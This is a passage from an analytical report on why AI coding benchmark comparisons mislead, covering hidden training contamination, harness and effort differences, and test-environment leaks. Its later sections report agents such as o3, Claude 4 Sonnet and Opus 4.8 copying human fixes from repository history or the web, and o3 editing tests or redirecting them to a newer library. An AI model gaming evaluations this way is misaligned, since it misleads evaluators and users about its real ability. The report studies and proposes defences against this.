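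In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 10,000 clean reasoning examples, plus three copies of each chosen test question with a solution from a stronger model. The test questions made up about 16% of the training set. The resulting model averaged 47.2% on the six benchmarks, 8.8 points more than a model trained only on the clean examples.

Some methods could detect the contamination at this stage. The best was LiRA, which compares the probabilities the model gives to its answers with those from a similar model. LiRA scored 89% and the plain loss method scored 75%, where guessing would score 50%.

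The researchers then trained the model further on only clean questions with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. LiRA's score fell to 80% and the loss method's to 61%. With a longer run of 156 steps, the loss method was close to guessing. But most of the gain from contamination remained. The contaminated model scored 45.6% after the clean training, compared with 40.5% for a model that was never contaminated.

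The traces faded because of clipping, which limits how much a single update can change the model. Correct answers to unseen questions vary more in probability than correct answers to familiar ones, and clipping mostly removes the influence of the outliers. According to the researchers' analysis, the model's confidence on unseen questions then catches up with its confidence on seen ones. An experiment supports this explanation: GRPO lowered the loss method's score by 14.2 points with clipping but by only 2.2 without it. Ordinary fine-tuning on additional clean data did not hide the contamination.

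Many small reasoning models are fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions and then trained with reinforcement learning. A developer who follows this standard process could therefore hide contamination without meaning to.

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained finished reasoning models only on the chosen test questions, with worked solutions. The table gives average benchmark scores before and after this training, and LiRA's score for telling the two halves apart, all in percent.

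| Model | Before | After | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4 | 60.1 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 42.5 | 47.3 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.8 | 69.2 | 65.6 |

The gains ranged from 3 to 12 points, and LiRA was never much better than guessing. The models' confidence rose about equally on both halves of each benchmark, so there was little difference to detect. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned how to reason about this kind of question instead of memorising particular solutions. If so, some of the gain could be real improvement on similar questions. CoDeC, which was not one of the ten methods, does not depend on a difference between the halves, but it also could not distinguish this kind of learning from contamination.

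The detection methods did worse on code even before reinforcement learning. On LiveCodeBench, LiRA scored 80% and the loss method 65% in the first experiment, and reinforcement learning reduced these scores to 71% and 54%. When the contamination came last in training, LiRA reached at most 61%. A small code model that passes these tests may still have trained on the benchmark.

Wang and colleagues recommend that developers publish copies of the model from several training stages. A copy from before reinforcement learning would let outsiders look for traces of contamination while they are still visible. They could also use a copy from before the final fine-tuning to check whether that step raised the score on one benchmark much more than on others.

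## How much do the harness and the number of attempts change the score?

A comparison can mislead if the two models ran under different conditions, even if neither has seen the test problems. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini solved 40.0% of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repository tasks, when run in Codex, the company's coding agent (not its 2021 model of the same name). The stronger GPT-5.4 solved only 34.7% in Terminus-2, a general-purpose harness. When both models ran in the same harness, GPT-5.4 led by 15 points in Codex and by 25 in Terminus-2.

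### What a harness controls

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, list five core parts of a modern harness:

- the tools for reading, searching, editing and testing code
- the management of context, meaning which earlier text the model still receives at each step
- a way to write down and update a plan
- subagents, which work on parts of the task with a fresh history
- skills, which are instructions the model can load when it needs them

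A harness also sets limits on steps, time and the length of each reply, and often the reasoning effort, which determines how much a model writes before it answers.

Harnesses differ greatly in how much they provide. mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines, gives the model a command line and little else. When the history no longer fits in the model's context window, the attempt ends. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add file tools and long instructions, and they shorten the history automatically. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the instructions and tool definitions sent with every step came to about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

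### The same model in different harnesses

Public leaderboards suggest that the harness matters almost as much as the model. On SWE-bench Verified, Hu and colleagues found a 19.4-point gap between the best and worst harness for the same model, and a 22.8-point gap between Claude models in the same harness. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a 99-task gap between harnesses running Claude Sonnet 4, but warns against reading such differences as causal, because teams choose their model and harness together and spend different amounts of effort tuning them. Most leaderboard entries also come from a single run.

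In a controlled experiment, Liu and Han tested whether changing the harness affects the score more than a rerun does. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated some of the runs with nothing changed. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the four models they tested on 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Where there are two figures, the second is from a rerun.

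| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6 | 71.5, 70.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9, 84.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.7, 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 of the tasks) | 93.4 | 93.1 | 95.1 |

No harness was best for every model, and most differences were small. On 45 harder tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as a rerun, while switching the model changed 26%.

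The clearest exception is Qwen3.8-27B, the small open model in the *GVS5H* headline, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. It trails the frontier model Claude Opus 5.5 by about 14 points in mini-SWE-agent and by 23 in OpenCode, so the gap is more than 50% wider in OpenCode.

Liu and Han suspect the limit on reply length. When a reply hits the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Liu and Han reran 73 tasks twice with a higher limit, and passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. That is six or seven more solved tasks per run, or about 1.5 points on the full set, so the limit may be only part of the explanation.

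Which harness scores higher also depends on the model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 harder tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent over two runs. A developer who recommends a harness after testing on only one model may be giving bad advice to people who use other models.

Other experiments found larger effects. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), seven harnesses running Qwen 3.6-flash differed by up to 24.3 points. Part of such a gap can come from how well each harness is connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han point out that one harness in that project scored 19.1% with a minimal connecting program and 73.4% with a full one. The three harnesses Liu and Han tested are all mature products, which may be why their scores differed less.

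The harness also seems to matter less for fixing reported issues as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores for the same models in mini-SWE-agent and in their makers' own harnesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in its maker's harness, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2% and 76.2%. The settings behind published scores don't always match, but Hu and colleagues found the same trend on the SWE-bench leaderboard. On more open-ended tasks, such as writing a whole program, however, they found that mainly the stronger models benefited from a complex harness. An elaborate harness may therefore narrow the gap between small and frontier models on SWE-bench but widen it on larger projects.

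### Fine-tuned models outside their training harness

Developers often fine-tune small coding agents on records of sessions in one harness. The model then learns that harness's tool commands and working routine along with how to fix bugs. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared fine-tuned open models with the models their developers had started from. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified, in percent:

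| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 29.0 | 8.0 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 37.6 | 8.4 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 15.6 | 26.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (starting model) | 25.2 | 14.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 20.4 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

The SWE-Lego and Nebius models were trained on sessions in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Nex-N1 was trained on a broader mix of formats and scored as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands, but its score still fell by more than half in mini-SWE-agent. SERA-32B, another fine-tuned model, scored between 26.4% and 54.2%, depending on the harness.

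Some of these failures are weak evidence of poor programming ability. SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode, lower than its starting model, because OpenCode couldn't parse the format of its tool commands and so found no valid action to carry out in most attempts. The failure still matters to people who use OpenCode, since the model barely works there.

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence, because the gap in points between a model's best and worst harness is larger after fine-tuning. The case is weaker in relative terms. Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its score when moved from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent before this fine-tuning, while the fine-tuned models Nex-N1 and SWE-Lego lost 69% and 29%. Differences in settings could also explain some of the fall, because the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores came from their developers, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran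 the other three harnesses themselves.

*Orchard* (2026) also tested its fine-tuned models in two harnesses, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent. The models solved 53.5% to 57.9% of tasks in the harness used for their training and 19.0% to 28.0% in the other. Scores dropped whichever harness was used for training, so the drop can't simply mean that one harness is worse.

A fine-tuned model's score therefore applies to the model in a particular harness. If its developer tests it in the harness it was trained in, but tests a frontier model in a harness that suits the frontier model poorly, both choices favour the small model. If an outside evaluator runs both models in mini-SWE-agent, this may lower the small model's score much more than the frontier model's.

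### Unequal reasoning effort and unequal attempts

Reasoning effort can matter as much as the harness. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, ran each model at three effort levels. In a harness called Pi, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Flash and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro both scored 48.0% at the highest level. Kimi scored 24.3% at the lowest level, so comparing Qwen at its highest level with Kimi at its lowest would put Qwen ahead by about 24 points.

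In 2025, Agentica and Together AI reported that their 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepCoder-14B, matched OpenAI's o3-mini on LiveCodeBench when o3-mini was set to low reasoning effort. Users can also run o3-mini at medium or high effort, so the result only supports the claim that DeepCoder-14B matches o3-mini at low effort. That is still impressive for a model of its size. Setting two models to "low" wouldn't necessarily make a comparison equal either, because each developer decides how much reasoning that level allows.

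Extra attempts raise a similar problem. Submitting the best of several attempts is one form of test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on each problem. Meta's CWM, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored about 54% on SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and about 65% with test-time scaling. If a rival solves 60% in one attempt, either side can claim a win by choosing which CWM score to cite. The fair way to judge the models is to compare their single-attempt scores, because the 65% score reflects Meta's whole system and used more computation than the rival had. If the rival also uses test-time scaling, it should cite the 65% score, and both sides should report how much computation they used.

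In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 71.2% with test-time scaling, using mini-SWE-agent. OpenAI's o3 scored 58.4% in the same harness. The fine-tuned model leads o3 by 5 points with one attempt and by 13 with test-time scaling, but only the 5-point lead comes from similar conditions. That lead is about 1.7 standard errors if the scores are independent. Test-time scaling added 7.7 points for the 30-billion-parameter model but only 1.8 for a 4-billion-parameter version.

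### Five Qwen models against one call to Fable 5

The October 2026 announcement by slee-persis compares a system of five models with a single frontier model. A French news report, *Une équipe de 5 modèles Qwen3.8-27B bat Fable 5 sur LiveCodeBench Hard*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. The five Qwen agents worked in Memdoor, a coding agent that can coordinate parallel tasks, checks and approval steps. They scored 9.6, while Fable 5 scored 8.0 in a single call.

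These conditions are unequal in at least two ways. The Qwen system had five agents and a workflow that could check their answers. Fable 5 had one call, so it presumably couldn't run its program, find an error and try again. The result is evidence that a system built from a small model can do well against a single answer from a frontier model, but not that Qwen3.8-27B itself matches Fable 5.

Testing Qwen3.8-27B in a single call would show how much the workflow adds to its score, and testing Fable 5 in the same workflow would show whether it gains as much. If it does, Fable 5 keeps its lead for anyone willing to pay for the extra calls.

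The score also depends on how the system picks its final answer. Competition problems usually come with a few sample inputs and outputs. A system can run each candidate program on these and discard the ones that fail, without access to the hidden tests. This is legitimate, and a user could do the same. If the system instead used the hidden tests to choose among the candidates, the result would be a pass@5 score, which isn't comparable with Fable's single attempt. It isn't clear from the headline which method the system used.

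A system described as "five models" may make more than five calls, because every check or revision by a model requires another one. The claim of "a fifth the price" depends on the total number of calls. It also depends on how much each model writes. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, Qwen3.8-27B produced 160 million tokens on the company's set of tests, compared with a median of 43 million for similar models. A low price per token therefore doesn't guarantee a low price per solved problem.

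Fable 5's settings could also change the result. Epoch AI lists the model's score at its maximum effort level, and a single call at a lower level could have scored considerably lower.

The problems' publication dates determine how much contamination could have helped either model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August. Only problems published after August are certain to be new to both. Problems published between the two releases could be in Qwen's training data but not in Fable 5's, which would favour the small model. By October, contest sites had published only about two months' worth of problems that were certain to be new, and only some of those would count as hard. With so few problems, a gap like 9.6 to 8.0 could easily be due to chance.

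The claim may still be useful to a buyer. If the workflow produces correct programs for less money than Fable 5 on problems neither model has seen, it doesn't matter to the buyer that one side made more calls.

### Ornith-1.0, a model trained to write its own harness

Developers can also train a model to build part of the harness. In June 2026, DeepReinforce released Ornith-1.0, a family of open coding models tuned from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. According to NeuronFeed, in each step of reinforcement learning the model first writes a harness for the task, then uses it to produce a solution. The reward applies to both, so training favours harnesses that lead to working solutions as well as the solutions themselves.

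The scores below are percentages. Those for the larger model come from the developer's model card, ornith-ai's *Ornith 1.0 35B*. Those for the smaller model come from Unsloth's *Ornith 1.0 9B*, a copy of the developer's card for that model. The developer ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 in two harnesses.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench, Terminus-2 | Terminal-Bench, Claude Code |
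|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornith-1.0-9B | 69.4 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.2 | 31.3 | 21.3 | 18.9 |
| Ornith-1.0-35B | 75.6 | 50.4 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 70.0 | 44.6 | 41.4 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 73.4 | 49.5 | 52.5 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 76.4 | 51.6 | 53.5 | 48.6 |

The cards compare Ornith only with other open models and describe its results as the best "among open-source models of comparable size", so anyone who says that Ornith beats a frontier model needs other evidence.

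On Terminal-Bench, Ornith's 35-billion-parameter model leads Qwen3.5-35B by 23 points in the Terminus-2 harness and by 24 in Claude Code. The smaller Ornith model's lead over Qwen3.5-9B is also nearly the same in both harnesses. Ornith therefore doesn't seem to depend on one harness the way SWE-Lego does, possibly because it was trained with many different ones. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the larger model leads Qwen3.5-35B by only 5.6 points and the newer Qwen3.6-35B by 2.2, which is about the standard error of a single score.

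Nobody outside DeepReinforce appears to have published a rerun of these benchmarks. The developer Simon Willison ran a compressed copy of the 35B model in Pi and wrote that his first impressions were "very good", particularly over many tool calls. *Benchmark validity?*, a post by Czavodsky on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares compressed copies of Ornith and another open model, GRM-3.2-Sky. Ornith won two small tests, 88 to 83 and 92 to 85, but Czavodsky called the comparison unfair because the copies used different compression methods. Neither Willison's trial nor Czavodsky's comparison is evidence for or against the scores in the table.

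A rerun would also have to use the right chat template, which is the code that turns a conversation and its tool results into the text a model receives. DeepReinforce changed Qwen's template for the Terminal-Bench runs to match the one used in training. One user reported in ornith-ai's discussion threads that the published template puts old reasoning back into the conversation and causes endless loops of tool calls. A faulty template could make the same model score much lower.

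### Three ways to equalise the conditions

Evaluators can compare two models using the same harness, each model's best harness, or the same budget, and each method measures something different.

Testing models in the same harness shows how the score changes when only the model changes. This is useful to researchers, and to programmers who want to keep their current tool. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed two leaderboards and estimated that, where the same harnesses ran several models, the model accounted for 81% to 91% of the variance in ability. The harness accounted for 5% to 14%, and the rest came from how well a particular model and harness worked together. The paper recommends running every new model in a reference harness such as mini-SWE-agent.

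A frontier model may lose little in such a setup. On 53 tasks in *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each solved 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 73.6% and 69.8%, respectively, in their makers' own harnesses. But the same harness doesn't suit every model equally, as the results for the fine-tuned Qwen models show. Changing the harness can even reverse a ranking. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat a MiniMax model on 45 SWE-bench tasks in Codex but lost to it in OpenCode. A ranking that holds in several harnesses is therefore stronger evidence than a ranking from one.

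**Running each model in its best harness** shows which complete product solves more tasks, which is what a buyer who can choose both the model and the harness wants to know. The harness can change the score considerably. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. A small model that scores 50% could be described as beating Opus 4.5 or losing to it, depending on which score is used.

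The weakness of this design is that someone has to find the best harness. A developer will usually put more work into its own model than into the baseline, and choosing a harness by its test score inflates that score, just as choosing a model version does. In one *Claw-SWE-Bench* experiment, an automatic method improved a harness using the same tasks that later measured its performance, which the paper says makes comparison with the other harnesses unequal. Tuning on a separate set of tasks would avoid the problem, as would giving each side a fixed tuning budget. *SceneWright* (2026), a benchmark for building 3D scenes with code, uses both designs. It runs each of its 11 models in the maker's harness and in OpenCode, with the same tools and time limit.

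**Comparing models at the same cost** shows how many tasks a user can get solved for a given amount of money, and it lets a cheaper model make more attempts. *ShellBench* estimates an average cost of $0.83 per run for Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the price of one Fable run would pay for six Sonnet runs. Whether six runs are better than one depends on how reliably the user can pick a correct answer, and checking the answers costs money too.

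Equal cost is hard to define, partly because the harness affects the bill. Liu and Han found that each task solved by GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in the pass rate. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. Prices also change, and a model that runs on the user's own computer has no list price. Its cost depends on the hardware, the electricity and how much of the day the machine is in use. A buyer considering a claim like "on a single GPU" also needs to know how long each answer takes, since five models that share one processor may be cheap but slow.

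## Can the test environment give the answer away?

Benchmark developers usually build repository tasks from bugs that people fixed long ago, and the agent may still have access to the fix. An agent that finds the fix can copy it instead of working out its own, and the hidden tests will pass either way.

### How a later fix stays in the repository

Most software projects use Git, a program that stores each saved change to the code as a commit. A copy of a project normally includes every commit. To prepare the Django username task, for example, someone has to copy the project and reset its files to the version from just before the repair. The file with the faulty pattern then looks as it did when Grosse reported the bug. But the reset changes only the visible files, so the commit that corrected the pattern can remain in Git's history folder, along with any tests added at the same time. An agent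 with a command line can list the later commits, find one whose description matches the issue, and read the change.

*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) also lists other places where an agent can find the answer: answer files left on the disk, the project's web page, and the task's own ID, which can contain the identifier of the commit with the fix. NIST, the US standards agency, found that its staff had left the solution to one hacking challenge in a configuration file, where agents discovered it.

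NIST calls this problem "solution contamination" and distinguishes it from contamination of the training data. A model can copy the fix even if the benchmark came out after the model did, so searching the training data or testing the finished model for memorised text won't reveal the problem. A leak in the environment is much easier to correct, because an evaluator can remove the fix and run the same model again, but can't remove the effect of contaminated training data from a finished model.

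### The SWE-bench loophole

In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported that agents working on SWE-bench Verified could see later versions of the projects they were repairing. In one run, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet was working on a bug in pytest, a program for testing Python code. The model searched the project's full history, found that the developers had fixed the bug in a later version, and decided to apply the same fix.

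The SWE-bench maintainers had written code to hide later commits and believed it was enough. They called the gap an ordinary programming mistake. They said that only recent models seemed to exploit it, in a tiny fraction of runs, and that the overall picture hadn't changed. But they had made only a quick preliminary search, had no automatic way to check the existing runs, and gave no exact count.

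NIST's check of its own runs suggests that the effect was small for the models of that time. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a language model to search the records of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and staff confirmed the successful cases by hand. Claude Opus 4 had viewed later commits in some runs but never the fix itself. OpenAI's o3 had downloaded and read newer versions of the code on two tasks, or 0.4% of the benchmark. NIST warns that its search may have missed cases.

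People mostly need a coding agent for bugs that nobody has fixed yet, and a score that includes copied fixes overstates how many of those the agent can fix. Some programmers argued that an agent should get credit for finding an existing fix, since a good developer also checks whether someone has already solved the problem. That is reasonable when a newer version of a library contains the repair.

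The maintainers removed the later commits from the environments and released them as new images, which are ready-made copies of a computer's files. They made further repairs in early 2026. Evaluators who had already downloaded the old images still had the leak.

### IQuest-Coder-V1 and 26 tasks

On January 1, 2026, IQuestLab, the AI research division of the Chinese hedge fund Ubiquant, released IQuest-Coder-V1, an open model with 40 billion parameters. It announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 77.2% and Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%.

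IQuestLab had also published the complete records of its runs, and outsiders who read them found that the model had been looking up later commits. By one count, it had used the commit history in 24.4% of its runs, which would be 122 of the 500 tasks. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), a review dated January 4, IQuestLab had used outdated images that still contained the later commits. The lab reran the evaluation in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%.

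The developers' project page, IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), now gives the corrected score and offers the evaluation program and full runs for download. It doesn't mention the earlier score or explain the change.

| | Score | Tasks solved | Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As announced | 81.4% | 407 | 21 more |
| After the correction | 76.2% | 381 | 5 fewer |

The correction removed 26 tasks from the model's solved total, far fewer than the 122 on which it had used the history. The model could probably solve many of the others without the history, and some of its searches may have found nothing useful. Part of the 5.2-point drop may also be ordinary variation between runs.

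The corrected result removes the evidence that the small model was ahead. It doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 is better, because the remaining one-point gap is about half the standard error of a single score on 500 tasks. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with five closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its uncorrected score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified would have beaten all five, but its corrected score of 76.2% ties for last with Gemini 3 Pro. The model still leads every other open model in the table, including Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters and scored 67.0%.

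The corrected score also belongs to only some members of the model family. The chart at the front of the technical report takes its LiveCodeBench score from a variant called Loop-Thinking and all its other scores from Loop-Instruct. Both process each text twice through the same layers, but Loop-Thinking was also trained to reason at length before answering. These are their scores, in percent, with the standard Instruct model for comparison:

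| Benchmark | Loop-Instruct | Loop-Thinking | Standard Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 48.5 | 81.1 | 46.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 51.3 | 30.0 | 52.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.2 | 76.2 | 70.4 |

Anyone who downloads Loop-Instruct because of the chart gets a model that solves 48.5% of LiveCodeBench. The 81.1% score belongs to Loop-Thinking, which does much worse on Terminal-Bench. The two variants' matching SWE-bench scores may be a copying error, because their scores are also identical on the next two benchmarks in the table, which test web browsing and the use of software tools. The standard Instruct model scored 5.8 points lower on SWE-bench Verified, so the choice of variant affects the score slightly more than the leak did.

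Publishing the runs exposed IQuestLab to criticism, but it let outsiders find the cause within days. It also suggests that IQuestLab had overlooked the leak rather than tried to hide it, since the runs contained the evidence. From the 81.4% figure alone, readers could have suspected contamination, selection or a favourable harness, but could not have identified the history as the cause. NIST makes the same argument for SWE-bench, whose public logs let people later assess how the loophole had affected the leaderboard.

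### Frontier agents that look up the fix

In 2026, Datacurve, the company behind the DeepSWE benchmark, audited how often frontier agents tried to recover human fixes from repository history. Its main concern was SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* (2026) explains that this benchmark's environments included each project's full history, with the human solution in it. AI Engineer (2026), in a summary of a talk about the audit, gives these rates:

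| Model | Runs with a reported attempt to recover the fix |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18% |
| Gemini models | about 1% on average |
| GPT models | none observed |

These figures count attempts, not successful recoveries. They show that some frontier models search the history much more often than others, but not how many points any model gained by doing so. The talk didn't give the exact number of runs or separate the rates by benchmark.

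Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its own models, measured the gain by running the same models in a standard environment and in a sealed one, without the old history and with almost no internet access (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0% in the sealed environment, and Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6 changed by less than one percentage point.

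The Opus 4.6 result is surprising, given that Datacurve reported attempts in a quarter of its runs. Many attempts may have failed, or the model may have been able to fix the same bugs without help. The two companies may also have used different prompts. Jain notes that telling a model to work without stopping led to more attempts.

Cursor also used a language model to review all 731 of Opus 4.8's standard runs, without telling it which had passed. In 57% of them, Opus 4.8 had found the merged fix or the repaired file online and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the repository's history. Removing only the history would therefore have left the more common source, online access, available.

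Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of the runs that passed, or about 400 tasks. With the environment sealed, it solved only about 103 fewer tasks, so it could probably have solved most of the 400 by itself. Like IQuest-Coder-V1, it copied many more answers than copying added to its score.

Some retrievals began with a clue in the environment. In one task, the agent had to repair jq, a program for processing data. It tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the test computer, but that copy was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent concluded that the bug had already been fixed and went looking for the fix. Another agent found a web page that displayed the benchmark's hidden tests and gold patch.

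Composer 2.5's results bear directly on claims about open models, because Cursor built it from the open model Kimi K2.5, as Digital Applied (2026) reports. Kimi K2.5 is not small, but the comparison has the same form as those for small models: a company tunes an open model and measures it against frontier models. These are some of Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has repository tasks in several programming languages:

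| Model and effort setting | Standard | Sealed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0 | 75.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8 | 74.4 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 by almost 3 points in the standard environment but lost to it by more than 4 in the sealed one. It also went from just ahead of both GPT models to behind them. Composer fell from ninth to last among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Cursor listed.

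The leak can also make an open model look closer to a frontier model than it is, even if the ranking stays the same. On SWE-bench Pro, Composer trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points in the standard environment and by 19 in the sealed one. If only the frontier model looks for fixes, the leak makes the open model look worse by comparison. For example, an open model that scored 75% without looking anything up would trail Opus 4.8 by 12 points in the standard environment but lead it by 2 in the sealed one.

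Some of the lost points may not have come from copying. A sealed environment also prevents an agent from reading documentation online, which programmers do all the time. Datacurve saw no GPT model try to recover a fix from the history, yet GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points. It may have found fixes online when it had access, or it may have lacked ordinary reference material when it didn't. Cursor's difference between the two scores is therefore only an estimate of the leak's effect.

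### Closing the leaks

The most direct remedy is to remove the later commits before the agent starts. For its SWE-bench Verified runs, Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the original issue and allows no network access. The agent can still read the earlier history, which may help it understand why the code is written as it is. Cursor instead removes the entire history, gives the agent a new repository with a single commit, and restores the original history only for scoring. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a similar setup that also blocks GitHub, where most of the fixes are public.

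Blocking all internet access can break a task, because many projects need to download other software before they run. NIST had left access open for this reason. Cursor allows connections only to an approved list of package registries, the sites that distribute such software. This may still let a model find the answer, since o3 had used a package installer to download the newest version of the library it was repairing and then read the source code. Cursor describes its restriction as a best-effort control.

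Grading also needs protection, because an agent can change the computer it works on. NIST found models editing the tests and, in o3's case, trying to make the tests load a newer version of the library instead of the repaired one. Neither method worked, because the grading program restored the tests and still used the agent's code. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) goes further. It grades only the code the agent has committed, in a clean, separate environment, so nothing else the agent installed or altered affects the score. Pass rates and model rankings stayed close to those of the first version, so such interference had probably not distorted the earlier results much.

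Evaluators can also examine the runs afterwards. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* requires developers who submit to the version 2.0 leaderboard to include a record of every passing attempt, and an attempt scores zero if the agent looked up the solution. Agents can still use the internet for legitimate purposes, but the rule depends on someone noticing the lookup.

Fixes to a benchmark don't reach every copy of it. The Center for AI Safety warns that the official SWE-bench Pro images for Harbor, a program for running agent benchmarks, may still lack its fixes. A developer can therefore run the current benchmark code on an old image and unknowingly get an inflated score. To rule this out, readers need the image version, the network rules and the runs published with the score.

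## Are the tests sound, and have frontier models seen them too?

Even in a sealed environment with the same harness for both models, a repository benchmark can give a wrong result. A correct fix may fail the hidden tests, or a model may reproduce the human fix from its training data. In February 2026, OpenAI reported both problems in SWE-bench Verified, which it had released 18 months earlier, and stopped publishing scores on it.

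### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

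In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required a particular way of writing the fix. For example, pylint, a program that checks Python code, includes a tool for drawing diagrams of it. One issue is a request for the diagrams to show the types that programmers declare for their variables. The human developer added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, but the issue never mentions it. If an agent fixes the diagrams without a function of that name, it gets an import error before any test runs.

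In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour the issue didn't describe. For example, one issue describes how a function in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, misses the solution 0 in certain cases when solving equations in remainder arithmetic. The developer fixed this along with two other reported problems, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described problem correctly and then fail the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

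The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full benchmark. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. If no model could pass the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%.

But models have scored above that. Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model from April 2026, averaged 93.9% over five runs, or about 470 tasks, according to Anthropic's system card. Even if it solved all 418 of the other tasks, it must have passed more than 50 of the 82 faulty tasks. The faults therefore make many of these tasks harder but not impossible. A model may guess a function's name from similar code in the project or remember it from training.

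Tests can also be too lenient, as they were in HumanEval. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that project maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing patches that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote for SWE-bench Verified. METR cautions that the agents had no chance to revise their patches after feedback, as a human developer could.

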